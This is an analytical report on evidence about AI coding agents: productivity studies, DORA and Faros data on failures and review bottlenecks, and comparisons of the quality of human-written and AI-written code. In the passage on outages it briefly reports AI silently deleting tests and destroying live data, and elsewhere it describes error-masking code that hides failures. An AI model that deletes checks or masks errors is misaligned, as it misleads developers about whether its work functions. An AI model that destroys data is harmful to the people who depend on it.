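On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had released three days earlier. The suspension lasted 19 days, and most of the model's users went back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair tasks, Fable 5 had scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 69.2%.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) treats the suspension as a natural experiment because developers lost the better model, Fable 5, without choosing to give it up. The paper compares 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. Having Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

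Hua also compared the week before and the week after five other Claude upgrades in 2026, using 15,442 pull requests from 1,208 developers who switched. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, the number of pull requests developers merged each week rose by 2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%). During the suspension, the Fable 5 users opened 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before the model's release and 5.2 after it came back.

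The paper's title claims more than this result shows. Developers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests, so the rate had little room to rise. Almost all of them merged their own, usually within half an hour, so a merge mostly means that the author was satisfied. The merge rate also doesn't measure how long the work took. If Fable 5 had halved the time for each change and developers had worked fewer hours instead of making more changes, Hua's figures would look the same. Hua could also identify the model only when a pull request's description named it, which is true of about 1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code.

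Hua suspects that developers mostly hand agents clear, simple tasks that the older model could already do. That seems plausible, and it would mean the benefit of a better model depends on whether developers start giving it harder work. The suspension cannot show how much an agent helps someone who had none, since nearly everyone in the comparison could still use one.

### Adding agents at Microsoft

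In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft engineers after the company gave them access to Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The adopters in the study were active engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5, 2026. The researchers used the output of engineers who never used either agent to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged over the following 115 days without the agents. The adopters merged 24% more than estimated, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

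The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found a gain that faded within months. Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is the additional gain from agents.

The engineers chose whether to use the agents, and keen adopters may have been about to speed up anyway. To check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues reran the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025. They found no gain, as expected if adopters weren't already speeding up. They also compared each engineer's weeks with and without an agent. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. Those figures are probably too high, because engineers have more reasons to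 open an agent in weeks when they code more.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped the study. They also note that counting pull requests can miss drawbacks such as added complexity.

### Heavy users and what developers believe

The largest differences come from comparing people who use AI a lot with people who don't. GitClear, which sells tools for measuring code, has direct data on AI use from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) uses this data to sort 2,172 developer-weeks (one developer's work in one week) by how heavily the developer used AI.

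| Per developer, per week | No AI | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Durable code change (GitClear's own score) | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Lines of code churn | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Minutes colleagues spent reviewing | 133 | 416 | 482 |

Harding sums up the gap as 4 to 10 times as much durable code, although the small group of power users scores about 14 times as high on GitClear's measure. Regular users also had over nine times as much code churn as non-users, so churn grew more than twice as fast as output. Some churn is healthy, since developers also rewrite code when requirements change or they find a better design.

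Harding, who runs GitClear, warns against crediting AI with the whole gap. Senior engineers, who were already productive, tend to adopt these tools early. So do startups, where the median developer produces 89% more durable code than at a large company. Developers also turn to AI in weeks when they are coding intensively anyway.

Harding compared regular users with themselves in the same week a year earlier and found that their output had risen by about 25%. Sorting weeks by AI use tends to pick busy weeks, which inflates the gain, but some of these developers may already have used AI in 2024, which would hide part of the gain.

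Surveys are cheaper than trials, but METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge their own speed. In a report on its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. The flaw it cites is that people struggle with complicated numerical questions.

The software company Atlassian asks developers every year how much time AI saves them. In the Atlassian (2025) survey, 68% reported saving more than ten hours a week. In 2026, 26% reported saving ten hours or more, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), and only 28% noticed less friction in their work than before AI.

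AI tools did not get worse in that year, so the fall probably has more to do with the people answering. They may have forgotten how long things used to take, or started counting the time they spend correcting the AI. The 2025 answers were also hard to believe. Atlassian has found that developers spend only 16% of their time coding, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Devs are spending only 16% of their time coding* (2026). That is 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week, so developers could not save ten hours on coding alone. Either AI helped a great deal with their other work or many of them guessed too high.

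### The bottleneck arithmetic

If coding takes up a share *p* of the time needed to deliver a change, and AI makes coding *s* times as fast, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − p) + p/s

Suppose a change takes 100 hours from request to release, and 30 of those go into coding. If coding becomes three times as fast, it takes 10 hours, and the total falls by 20%, to 80 hours. If the team can use the saved hours for more work, it delivers 25% more changes. If coding took no time, the total would still be 70 hours.

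| Share of time spent coding | Time saved if coding is three times as fast | Time saved if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 11% | 16% |
| 25% | 17% | 25% |
| 30% | 20% | 30% |
| 35% | 23% | 35% |

According to Dubach, the 25% to 35% range is the consultancy Bain's estimate and covers both writing and testing code. The rest of the time goes into work such as review, meetings and finding out what people want.

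The formula assumes that everything except coding takes as long as before. The saving is larger if AI also speeds up debugging and testing, and smaller if the new code takes longer to review and repair. In the 100-hour example, the whole saving disappears if the other work grows from 70 hours to 90. That 29% increase seems plausible for a team whose agents write several times as much code.

The 25% rise in output also depends on the saved hours being useful elsewhere, which they won't be if the team's reviewers are already fully booked.

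To estimate how tight these bottlenecks are, Demirer and colleagues model each stage of production as combining the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the two. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort to match, while at one or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of people. At 0.25, even an unlimited supply of code adds a limited amount. For example, if 1% more incoming code normally raises a stage's output by 0.5%, their formula implies that unlimited code would multiply that output by (1 − 0.5)^(−1/3), an increase of about 26%.

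Another bottleneck may come after release. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores since mid-2025, but found no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet.

### The best current estimate

In early 2026, developers who choose to use coding agents probably finish about 20% to 30% more work. The Microsoft study finds a 24% increase, and GitClear's comparison of developers with their earlier selves finds about 25%. Demirer and colleagues find 20% more releases from agents that work alongside the developer and 30% more from all the tools together. METR's returning developers finished 22% more tasks per hour.

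The agreement among these studies is less reliable than it looks because they measure different things and err in different directions. METR's follow-up probably missed the developers and tasks that gain most. The other three compare people who chose to use AI, and partly rely on measures that AI can inflate. An average gain near zero or as high as 50% would not be very surprising. The gain certainly differs between people, and an expert in a huge old codebase probably gains less than someone starting a new project.

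The estimate may also be out of date. Developers now have stronger models than any in the Microsoft or METR data, and Hua's results show only that upgrades did not change how often people merged their work. These figures describe individuals, while DORA and the analytics company Faros collect data on whole teams and companies.

Developers who use AI write much more code but finish only modestly more work. In the figures from Demirer and colleagues, developers with all the AI tools write about 17 times as many lines but make only 1.3 times as many releases, which is about 13 times as many lines per release. Developers may soon delete many of those lines, but somebody has to maintain the rest.

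## Do organisations that code with AI ship more failures?

Developers who use coding agents probably finish 20% to 30% more work. We have to look at teams and companies to see whether more of the resulting releases fail, and most of that evidence comes from DORA's surveys and records that Faros collects.

A small rise in the failure rate matters more when the number of changes is rising too. Suppose a team releases 100 changes a month and 5% fail, or 5 changes. With AI, it releases 150 and 6% fail, or 9 changes. The failure rate has risen by a fifth, but the number of failures has risen by 80%. Users may be happy with the trade because they also get 141 working changes instead of 95, but the engineers who respond to nine failures a month instead of five may not be.

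### How DORA arrives at its estimates

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. They described their team's releases, including how often a release needs an immediate fix. They also reported how much they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. People tend to answer these three AI questions alike, so DORA combines the answers into one score for "AI adoption".

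A statistical model then compares respondents who share the same traits, working environment and processes but have different AI scores. DORA calls the average difference in their answers, for example about failed releases, the estimated effect of AI adoption.

In 2024, DORA estimated that every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more delivery instability. These are relative changes, so 7.2% more instability doesn't mean that seven more releases in every hundred fail. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but people who used AI more still reported more instability. The effect on instability was the second largest of the ten DORA estimated that year, after the effect on people's sense of their own effectiveness.

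None of the 2025 effects was very large. DORA plotted them in standard deviations on a scale that ends at 0.2, and an effect of that size would move an average respondent to about the 58th percentile. In 2024, DORA reported effects as percentages and used a different adoption score, so we can't tell from the two surveys whether the link between AI adoption and instability grew or shrank.

Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved before instability, since companies are always under pressure to move faster. In DORA's surveys, unstable delivery goes with worse products and more burnout. DORA found no sign that this harm was weaker among heavier users of AI, which counts against the argument some people make that instability matters less when AI helps a team repair things quickly.

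But heavier users also reported better code. Across the whole survey, 59% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their code and 10% thought it had made it worse. This could be consistent with more failures if each line is as good as before but there are many more lines, in bigger changes. Developers may also overrate code they have just produced.

Google, which runs DORA, sells AI models and cloud services, and other companies sponsored the 2025 survey. The instability result runs against Google's commercial interests, which makes it a little more believable. The survey's age is a bigger problem, because in mid-2025 61% of respondents had never used AI as an agent that makes changes with little supervision. The results therefore mostly describe chatbots and autocomplete.

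### The 2026 document is a calculator

DORA does not appear to have published an annual survey report for 2026. According to the title of *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), published in November, Google was leaving the programme, so it isn't clear who would run the next survey.

What DORA did publish is a guide for managers, DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026). Google Cloud's consulting team co-wrote it and invites readers to get in touch for help. It explains how to estimate the financial return on AI tools, and includes a worked example for an imaginary company with 500 technical staff:

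- The company goes from 50 releases a year to 56.
- Its failure rate goes from 5% to 6%.
- Each failure takes four hours to fix and each hour costs $100,000.

Failures therefore rise from 2.5 to 3.36 a year, which costs an extra $344,000. That is far less than the $11 million of staff time that the example assumes AI will save, and the first-year return is 39%.

The 6% is an assumption that DORA chose to illustrate the link it had found between AI and instability, and InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) correctly describes it that way. The guide also concludes that developers lose less time to failures than they gain from AI, because the effect on individual effectiveness was larger than the effect on instability. This doesn't follow, because the effects are measured in standard deviations of two different survey scores, and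 comparing them cannot show how much time anyone gained or lost.

### What Faros found in the logs

Faros sells software that collects data from engineers' tools, such as task trackers and code repositories, so it doesn't need to rely on surveys. Its report *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) used about two years of records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

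| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks finished per developer | +33.7% |
| Large features finished per developer | +66.2% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged with no review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
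| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

An incident here is a failure in software that people are already using. In the roughly one tenth of the data that also covers releases, teams released 11.7% less often, and the time from recording a change to releasing it rose by 480%, although Faros warns that this varied greatly between companies.

Faros reported only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so its results are probably more uniform than what its customers experienced. Most companies have also used more AI every year, so the high-use quarters are mostly recent. If a company gained customers, cut staff or started recording incidents more carefully over those two years, Faros's comparison also includes the effects of those changes.

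Even so, the bug figures are consistent with each other. If each developer merges 16.2% more pull requests and each pull request contains 28.7% more bugs, bugs per developer should rise by about 50%, close to the 54% that Faros found. Developers also finished 33.7% more tasks, so bugs per finished task rose by about 15%.

Faros's two incident figures don't fit together. If incidents rose by 57.9% and each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%, assuming the number of developers stayed the same. For the reported rise of 242.7%, the total number of pull requests would have to fall by more than half while each developer merged more of them. More likely, the two figures come from different sets of teams, or some teams with hardly any incidents at the start pull up the average. For example, a team that goes from one incident per thousand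 pull requests to five has a 400% increase. Either way, Faros's statement in one passage that "incidents have tripled" is wrong by its own count of monthly incidents.

A rise of about a third per pull request is easier to believe, and it's close to the figure for bugs. Pull requests also got 51% bigger, so bugs per line of changed code may have fallen. Faros plans to study this in a later edition. Whether the code is getting worse is a separate question from how often releases fail.

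### Whose number is it?

The 242.7% figure has been widely repeated and is often credited to DORA. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) presents it as a finding of DORA's guide for managers, next to the 5% and 6% from the worked example, but the guide doesn't contain it. Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026* (2026) credits DORA's 2025 survey with two other figures, 21% more tasks and 98% more merged pull requests, which Dubach correctly traces to an earlier Faros study. The confusion may have started with Faros's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which discusses DORA's results and Faros's own data side by side.

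| Figure | Who produced it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability per 25% more AI adoption | DORA, 2024 | Estimate from a survey |
| 21% more tasks, 98% more merged pull requests, 9% more bugs | Faros, 2025 | Company records, over 10,000 developers |
| 242.7% more incidents per pull request, 57.9% more incidents per month | Faros, 2026 | Company records, 22,000 developers |
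| Failure rate rising from 5% to 6% | DORA, 2026 | Assumption in a worked example |

Osmani correctly attributes the figures to Faros but misreports them, describing the defect rate per developer as rising "from 9% to 54%". Bugs per developer rose by 9% in Faros's first study and by 54% in its second.

The return estimated by DORA's calculator depends heavily on which source is used for the rise in failure rate. If the failure rate in the worked example rose by 242.7% instead of 20%, it would reach about 17%, and the extra failures would cost about $2.8 million. The first-year return would drop from 39% to about 9%.

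The two Faros studies also disagree. The first found that merged pull requests rose by 98%, while the second, a year later and with better AI tools, found a rise of 16.2%. Pull requests grew in size by 154% in the first study and 51.3% in the second. Faros treats the studies as separate snapshots of different companies and suspects that slow reviews now limit the number of merges. The figures may also depend heavily on which customers are in the sample.

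### Why reviews pile up

In the 2026 data, developers merged 16% more pull requests, but the median pull request spent more than five times as long in review. A small increase in work often causes a much longer wait when the people handling it are nearly fully booked.

Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 20 pull requests a week and 16 arrive. If arrivals and review times both vary at random, the standard formula for a simple queue gives an average time from submission to approval of 1/(20 − 16) of a week, or 1.25 working days. If 19 arrive, it is 1/(20 − 19), or one working week. So 19% more pull requests quadruple the average approval time, because the reviewers have almost no spare time to catch up after a busy day, and at 21 a week the queue would keep growing.

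AI also makes each pull request slower to review. Pull requests are larger, and DORA and Faros point out that AI-written code tends to look right even when it isn't. Reviewers can't skim it for obvious mistakes and have to work out what the code was meant to do. DORA calls the extra time a "verification tax".

Developers start something else while they wait for review, and when the comments arrive they have to remember what the first change was about. Faros found that they dealt with 67% more pull requests on an average day, and that 26% more unfinished tasks had gone a week or longer without activity.

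The 31.3% rise in unreviewed merges suggests that some teams skip review when they can't clear their review queue. Slow reviews also help explain why faster coding adds so little to delivery. RedMonk (2025) recalls guessing, after DORA's 2024 results, that by speeding up coding the industry had "identified and elevated the wrong constraint".

Some relief may come from AI reviewers. They commented on 25% of pull requests in Faros's data, up from none in the earlier study. Faros would rather have better code arrive for review in the first place, and recommends giving agents more information about a company's standards and past decisions. (Faros sells software for this kind of control over AI, so its advice is convenient.)

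Spotify reviewed its quality and reliability controls after AI more than doubled the number of code changes it merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). It changed its testing, its monitoring of running systems and its capacity for undoing bad releases. Monitoring systems better and undoing bad releases faster shortens failures rather than preventing them, which is sensible for a company that expects more of them.

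### Signs of recovery, and of doubt

By autumn 2026 some of the damage seemed to be easing. CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, analysed more than 22 million test runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), published in the company's newsletter, reports that the pass rate for runs on teams' shared code had recovered from a five-year low. Teams were also repairing broken shared code sooner, even though they were running more checks. But most teams still weren't delivering faster. Test runs on unfinished work had risen by 40% since early in the year, so developers were starting more than they could finish.

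Users never see a failed test run, so the recovery doesn't prove that releases got safer. The recovery does fit DORA's predicted "J-curve", a temporary dip while companies learn to use AI. But DORA doesn't predict how deep the dip will be or how long it will last, so a company with worsening results can always assume that the dip isn't over.

*AI in engineering* (2026), from DX, another company that sells tools for measuring engineering work, found that developers considered their code easier to understand but had less confidence in changes to it. It also lists the size of pull requests and failure rates among its concerns. Readable code can still be risky to change. The online shop's checkout page could be easy to read, and a change to it could still cause the wrong refunds. An author who let an agent find its way around the program may never have learned which parts affect each other.

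Teams surveyed by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, also described pressure on reviews and worries about reliability (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*).

Outages caused by AI code are much harder to count than worries about them. Gene Kim, a software author who wrote the foreword to DORA's 2025 survey and is enthusiastic about AI coding, has seen AI silently delete tests and even destroy live data. But incident records usually show which release broke something, and seldom who or what wrote the faulty lines. According to DX, AI now writes more than half of all merged code. It would therefore play a part in a large share of outages even if its code were as reliable as human-written code, so a survey in which most companies blame some outage on AI wouldn't prove much.

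The 57.9% rise in monthly incidents that Faros reports is probably the most useful figure, because it counts failures in running systems, whoever wrote the code. But it does not show how many of the extra incidents AI caused.

### Does AI amplify what is already there?

DORA's main explanation for its mixed results is that AI magnifies the strengths of good organisations and the problems of struggling ones. If that's right, the average effect combines two very different groups. Companies with good automated tests and loosely coupled systems would probably get the speed without many of the failures, and others should put these in place before buying more AI.

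Some evidence supports this. In the same foreword, Kim describes a trial at Adidas in which teams with loosely coupled systems and quick feedback became 20% to 30% more productive, while teams whose work was tightly coupled to the company's central business software gained little or nothing. DORA also cites Stanford research that found gains of 35% to 40% on simple new projects but often 10% or less on complex old code.

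CircleCI's yearly data suggest that a few teams get most of the benefit. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* reports that average activity on CircleCI rose by 59% in a year, with most of the gain going to the top 5% of teams. TechIntelPro's *Perforce 2026 DevOps Report* describes a survey of 820 people in which 70% of organisations said that mature delivery practices directly influence their success with AI. This survey deserves the least weight, because most respondents were senior executives explaining their own success to a company that sells delivery tools.

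Unlike DORA, Faros found that companies with strong engineering before AI had the same rise in bugs, incidents and review times as everyone else. It attributes the difference to DORA's reliance on surveys, since developers feel faster well before the consequences reach them. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because DORA's respondents did report more instability.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because nearly all the evidence for the amplifier view is about speed, while Faros's objection is about failures. Good engineering could determine how much faster a company gets without protecting it from the extra failures. Faster coding puts the same pressure on reviewers at companies with good engineering, and those that speed up more will have more changes to review.

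The amplifier claim is also true by definition if companies count as strong because they do well with AI. A fair test has to judge companies by how they performed before they adopted it, as Faros says it did. But Faros's customers pay to have their engineering measured, so the sample may contain few very disorganised companies, and differences between good and fairly good ones are hard to see. Each side's conclusion also suits what it sells. DORA advises companies to invest in internal platforms, which Google Cloud can provide, and Faros advises them to put controls on their AI.

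None of this evidence comes from an experiment. A company rushing to meet a deadline might push its developers to use AI and skip tests, and its failures would rise even if the AI's code were perfect. In DORA's survey, the same person reports both the AI use and the failures, and part of the AI score is how much that person trusts AI. People are likely to trust AI more when things are going well, which would make AI look better than it is.

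A large company could do better by giving new agents to randomly chosen teams some months before the others and comparing their failed releases. It would need to be very large, though, because reliably detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6% takes about 8,000 releases in each group. If each team released once a week, like the one in DORA's example, that would mean about 160 teams in each group for a year. A single team would almost certainly be unable to detect the same rise from its own releases.

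## Is AI-written code worse, or is there only more of it?

The extra failures that DORA and Faros report could mean that AI writes worse code than people do, or that it writes code of about the same quality but much more of it. Telling these explanations apart requires both the density of flaws, usually given per thousand lines, and their volume, or total number.

Suppose the online shop's developers write 10,000 lines a month by hand and then start using AI. The table shows two ways their monthly defects could double.

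| | Lines per month | Defects per thousand lines | Defects per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10,000 | 5 | 50 |
| With AI, same density | 20,000 | 5 | 100 |
| With AI, lower density | 25,000 | 4 | 100 |

In the last row, the code is 20% cleaner line for line, and the developers still have twice as many defects to repair.

Whether customers are worse off depends on how many more features the extra lines deliver. Suppose the shop used to deliver ten features a month, with five defects each. If the 25,000 lines deliver 25 features, each has only four defects. But developers who use AI probably finish 20% to 30% more work, so 13 features is more realistic, and each would have nearly eight defects. Defects per line can also fall just because the code is wordier. A developer who writes twice as many lines for the same job and makes the same number of mistakes halves their defect density.

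The teams in the Faros data may be producing more code rather than worse code, since they had about 15% fewer bugs per changed line but about 50% more bugs per developer.

Commits on GitHub rose sixfold in a year, to 7.4 billion a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. Agents commit often, so the amount of code probably grew less. But if the share of commits with a flaw had stayed the same, there would be six times as many flawed commits.

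### What changed between 2023 and 2026

GitClear, the measurement company that Harding runs, worked with its partner GitKraken to analyse 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports the main results.

| What GitClear measured | Change by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Repeated blocks of five or more lines | +81% |
| Code that developers moved, a sign of refactoring | −70% |
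| Updates to, or removals of, code untouched for over a year | −74% |
| Calls from new code to other functions | −35% |
| Code that can hide errors | +47% |

AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of the total. LeadDev does not explain how GitClear identified them, although Harding had usage data from the AI tools themselves for the January study of heavy users. The method hardly matters for the percentages in the table, which compare all commits, human and AI together, from one year to another. They show how coding changed while AI spread, not how AI's code differs from people's.

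If developers now start more new projects, a smaller share of their changes will involve old code, whether people or AI write the code. The baseline also includes some AI use, since Copilot and ChatGPT were both available by 2023. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* describes an earlier study of 211 million lines. In that study, moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to under 10% in 2025, while copied code rose from 8% to 18%.

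That earlier study measured moved code as a share of all changes, and the 70% fall is probably a fall in share too. If so, developers may be refactoring as much as ever, since the amount of moved code would be unchanged if the total number of changed lines had grown 3.3 times. But there would then be more code to keep in order and no more refactoring.

### Sound lines, worse program

Refactoring matters even if every new line is correct. Suppose an agent adds wholesale orders to the shop and writes a price calculation for them. Later it adds gift cards with another price calculation, and so on until the shop has five. All five are correct and pass their tests, so they add nothing to a count of defects per line. Then the tax rules change, and a developer updates four copies and misses the fifth. The defect will be recorded against the tax change rather than the agent's duplicate code.

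Harding complains of exactly this, a codebase with five "similar yet different" implementations. In *AI is writing more code than ever, but is it good enough?*, an article for a software-testing company, Mackay (2026) interprets the GitClear figures in the same way, arguing that AI does not necessarily write bad code but that people are neglecting the maintenance that keeps a codebase healthy.

Error-masking code makes defects harder to count. GitClear's measure of such code includes instructions that catch an error and carry on, operators that skip over a missing value, and placeholder functions. If the shop's program asks a bank for the euro exchange rate and gets no answer, a checkout without error handling stops and somebody notices. If the code instead catches the error and uses a rate of 1, the shop charges €80 for an $80 order, the dashboard doesn't record a failed release, and nobody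 notices until the accounts don't add up.

Harding thinks this happens because working out which inputs a function might receive takes time and tokens (the units of text that models process), while code that never raises an error looks finished. Some of this error handling is sensible, but a count can't separate it from the lazy kind, so maintainers have to do that later, case by case. Harding is also somewhat encouraged that duplication and churn are growing more slowly than before.

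### The same functions, written by people and by models

A direct test needs human and AI code for the same task. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) took 507,044 Python and Java functions from about 17,000 public GitHub projects. Three models (a 2023 version of ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder) each wrote a version of every function from the original's short description. The researchers then ran static analysis tools on the original and the three AI versions.

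The "defects" they report are static analysis warnings, many of them harmless. The table's figures per thousand lines are estimates based on their totals and average function lengths.

| | Human | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: average lines per function | 12.7 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Python: functions with a warning | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Python: warnings per thousand lines | 118 | 94 | 217 | 451 |
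| Python: functions with a security warning | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java: average lines per function | 13.4 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Java: functions with a warning | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| Java: warnings per thousand lines | 68 | 86 | 163 | 90 |
| Java: functions with a security warning | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |

Whether Qwen's Java looks better or worse than human Java depends on the measure. Fewer of its functions had warnings, but it had about a third more warnings per line, because its functions were less than half as long. Counting per function seems fairer, since both versions were supposed to do the same job, but only if the shorter version does all of it. Cotroneo and colleagues could not run the code, so it is unknown whether it does. Missing code can make the results look better, because an empty function gets no warnings, and DeepSeek returned almost 20,000 empty functions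 in each language.

Whether people or ChatGPT did better in Python also depends on one rule. Nearly half of the human warnings were for using a part of the program that its author had marked as internal, which experienced developers often do on purpose. Without that rule, the human rate drops to about 63 warnings per thousand lines and ChatGPT's only to about 91, so ChatGPT has more warnings than people instead of fewer.

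The AI code was better structured. Its functions had fewer branches in both languages, and the human Java triggered more warnings about tangled logic. The models' typical fault was writing functions that accept an input and never use it, as if the shop's price function took a discount code and never applied it. Qwen did this 213,264 times in Python.

AI did worse on security, especially in Java. In Python, ChatGPT's code had 13,419 warnings for command injection, a flaw that can let an attacker run their own commands on the computer, compared with 2,243 in the human-written code. People forgot to check for unusual conditions more often than AI did.

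The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. The human functions came from popular projects, where people had probably reviewed and corrected them, while each model had one attempt and could not see the rest of the program. All three models are also far weaker than the ones developers use today. The results therefore provide little evidence about the code that teams release now.

### AI code that developers accepted

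*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines code that developers had put into public projects. The researchers looked for signs that an AI tool had written it, such as a comment reading "generated by ChatGPT", and used rules and a language model to discard irrelevant mentions. This gave them 7,471 whole files and 36,855 smaller pieces of code. They compared each with one or two human-written samples from the same project, in the same language, that predated AI tools.

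Most of the 77 properties measured either did not differ reliably between AI and human code or differed very little. The two had similar length, branching and nesting, and AI code had more comments. The larger differences were in other properties.

| | AI code | Human code |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings per thousand lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| High-risk warnings per thousand lines | 0.514 | 0.520 |
| Duplicated lines | 14.3% | 27.6% |
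| Days until another developer changed it | 28 | 11 |

AI code had a higher density of high-risk warnings in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and a lower density in C++, Java and Python. It also contained fewer passwords and access keys written directly into the program.

For the first week, developers revised AI and human code about equally often. Over 30 and 90 days, they revised the AI code more often, more people were involved in the revisions, and the code took longer to stabilize. A minority of cases accounted for most of this extra work. The later difference could mean that AI code has problems that take weeks to appear. But the human samples are older, so it may instead be that developers now revise all code more often.

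Mao and colleagues' sample also seems to consist mostly of small snippets. The AI commits were smaller than the human ones, whereas Faros found that pull requests got bigger as teams used more AI. Developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may also be more careful than most. In the study's first version, manual checks found that 85% to 88% of accepted samples were AI code. The mislabelled rest would make the AI and human groups look more alike.

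Cotroneo's group and Mao's group disagree on security. The most likely reason is that developers reject bad suggestions and edit others before code reaches the repository, so accepted code should be better than raw output. However, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that repository studies do not compare AI code with human code that does the same job. If developers give AI the easy work, its code will look good for that reason alone.

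The disagreement over duplication is harder to resolve. GitClear found much more of it as AI spread, while Mao and colleagues found half as much in AI code as in human code. One possible explanation is that people have had more time to copy older code, which would raise the human figure. Another is that GitClear's period includes agents that edit whole projects, while Mao and colleagues mostly studied snippets. Neither explanation has been tested, so we can't safely claim that AI code is more repetitive line for line.

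### The faults developers blame on AI

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, sorted the faults that developers attribute to AI into 87 types. They used three sources:

- 230 commits in which a developer fixed something and blamed an AI tool for it
- 453 exchanges with ChatGPT in which the code contained a visible mistake
- 185 passages from interviews with 20 people who code with AI

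About 39% of the faults made the program do the wrong thing, and another quarter stopped it from building or running, often because the AI had called a function that does not exist. Only 12% were maintainability problems. The rest included poor tests, slow code and wrong settings.

In one commit, Copilot updated a script to download a newer version of OpenSSL, a widely used security library. It changed the version number correctly but made up the new checksum, the code the script uses to confirm that the download is genuine. The script would have fetched the right file and then rejected it. In another project, a developer complained that Copilot was sorting the options in a poll alphabetically "for no reason".

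In one conversation, ChatGPT introduced a structural fault by writing a new version of a component that the project already had, and the developer had to tell it to reuse the existing one. Half of the interviewees complained about duplicated code.

Tufano and colleagues found different problems in different sources. Fundamentally wrong approaches turned up 54 times in conversations and seven times in commits, presumably because developers notice them before committing the code. Maintainability came up in 19 of the 20 interviews, far more often than you would expect from its 12% share. Developers seldom complain about badly organised code in commit messages, but they will mention it when interviewed.

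The catalogue cannot show how often AI makes these mistakes, because Tufano and colleagues built it by searching for commits in which developers blamed AI and conversations in which ChatGPT apologised. They do not know how much AI code caused no trouble, and they have no comparable list of human mistakes, since developers rarely name the person who caused a bug. As a check, they read 30 conversations without an apology and found relevant faults in two. That does not give an error rate either, because a conversation shows only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Eight of the 20 interviewees thought that many AI faults resemble human ones.

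### What the measurements miss

All these comparisons depend on knowing whether AI wrote the code, which the code itself rarely shows. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of more than 6,000 repositories, uses commits whose records name an AI tool, and it acknowledges that this misses other AI-assisted changes. Automatic searches can also count the wrong project. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) describes a nine-year-old JavaScript utility whose listed address now leads to an unrelated blockchain project. Without an extra check, the utility would have been credited with that project's 3,135 commits and 273 signs of AI.

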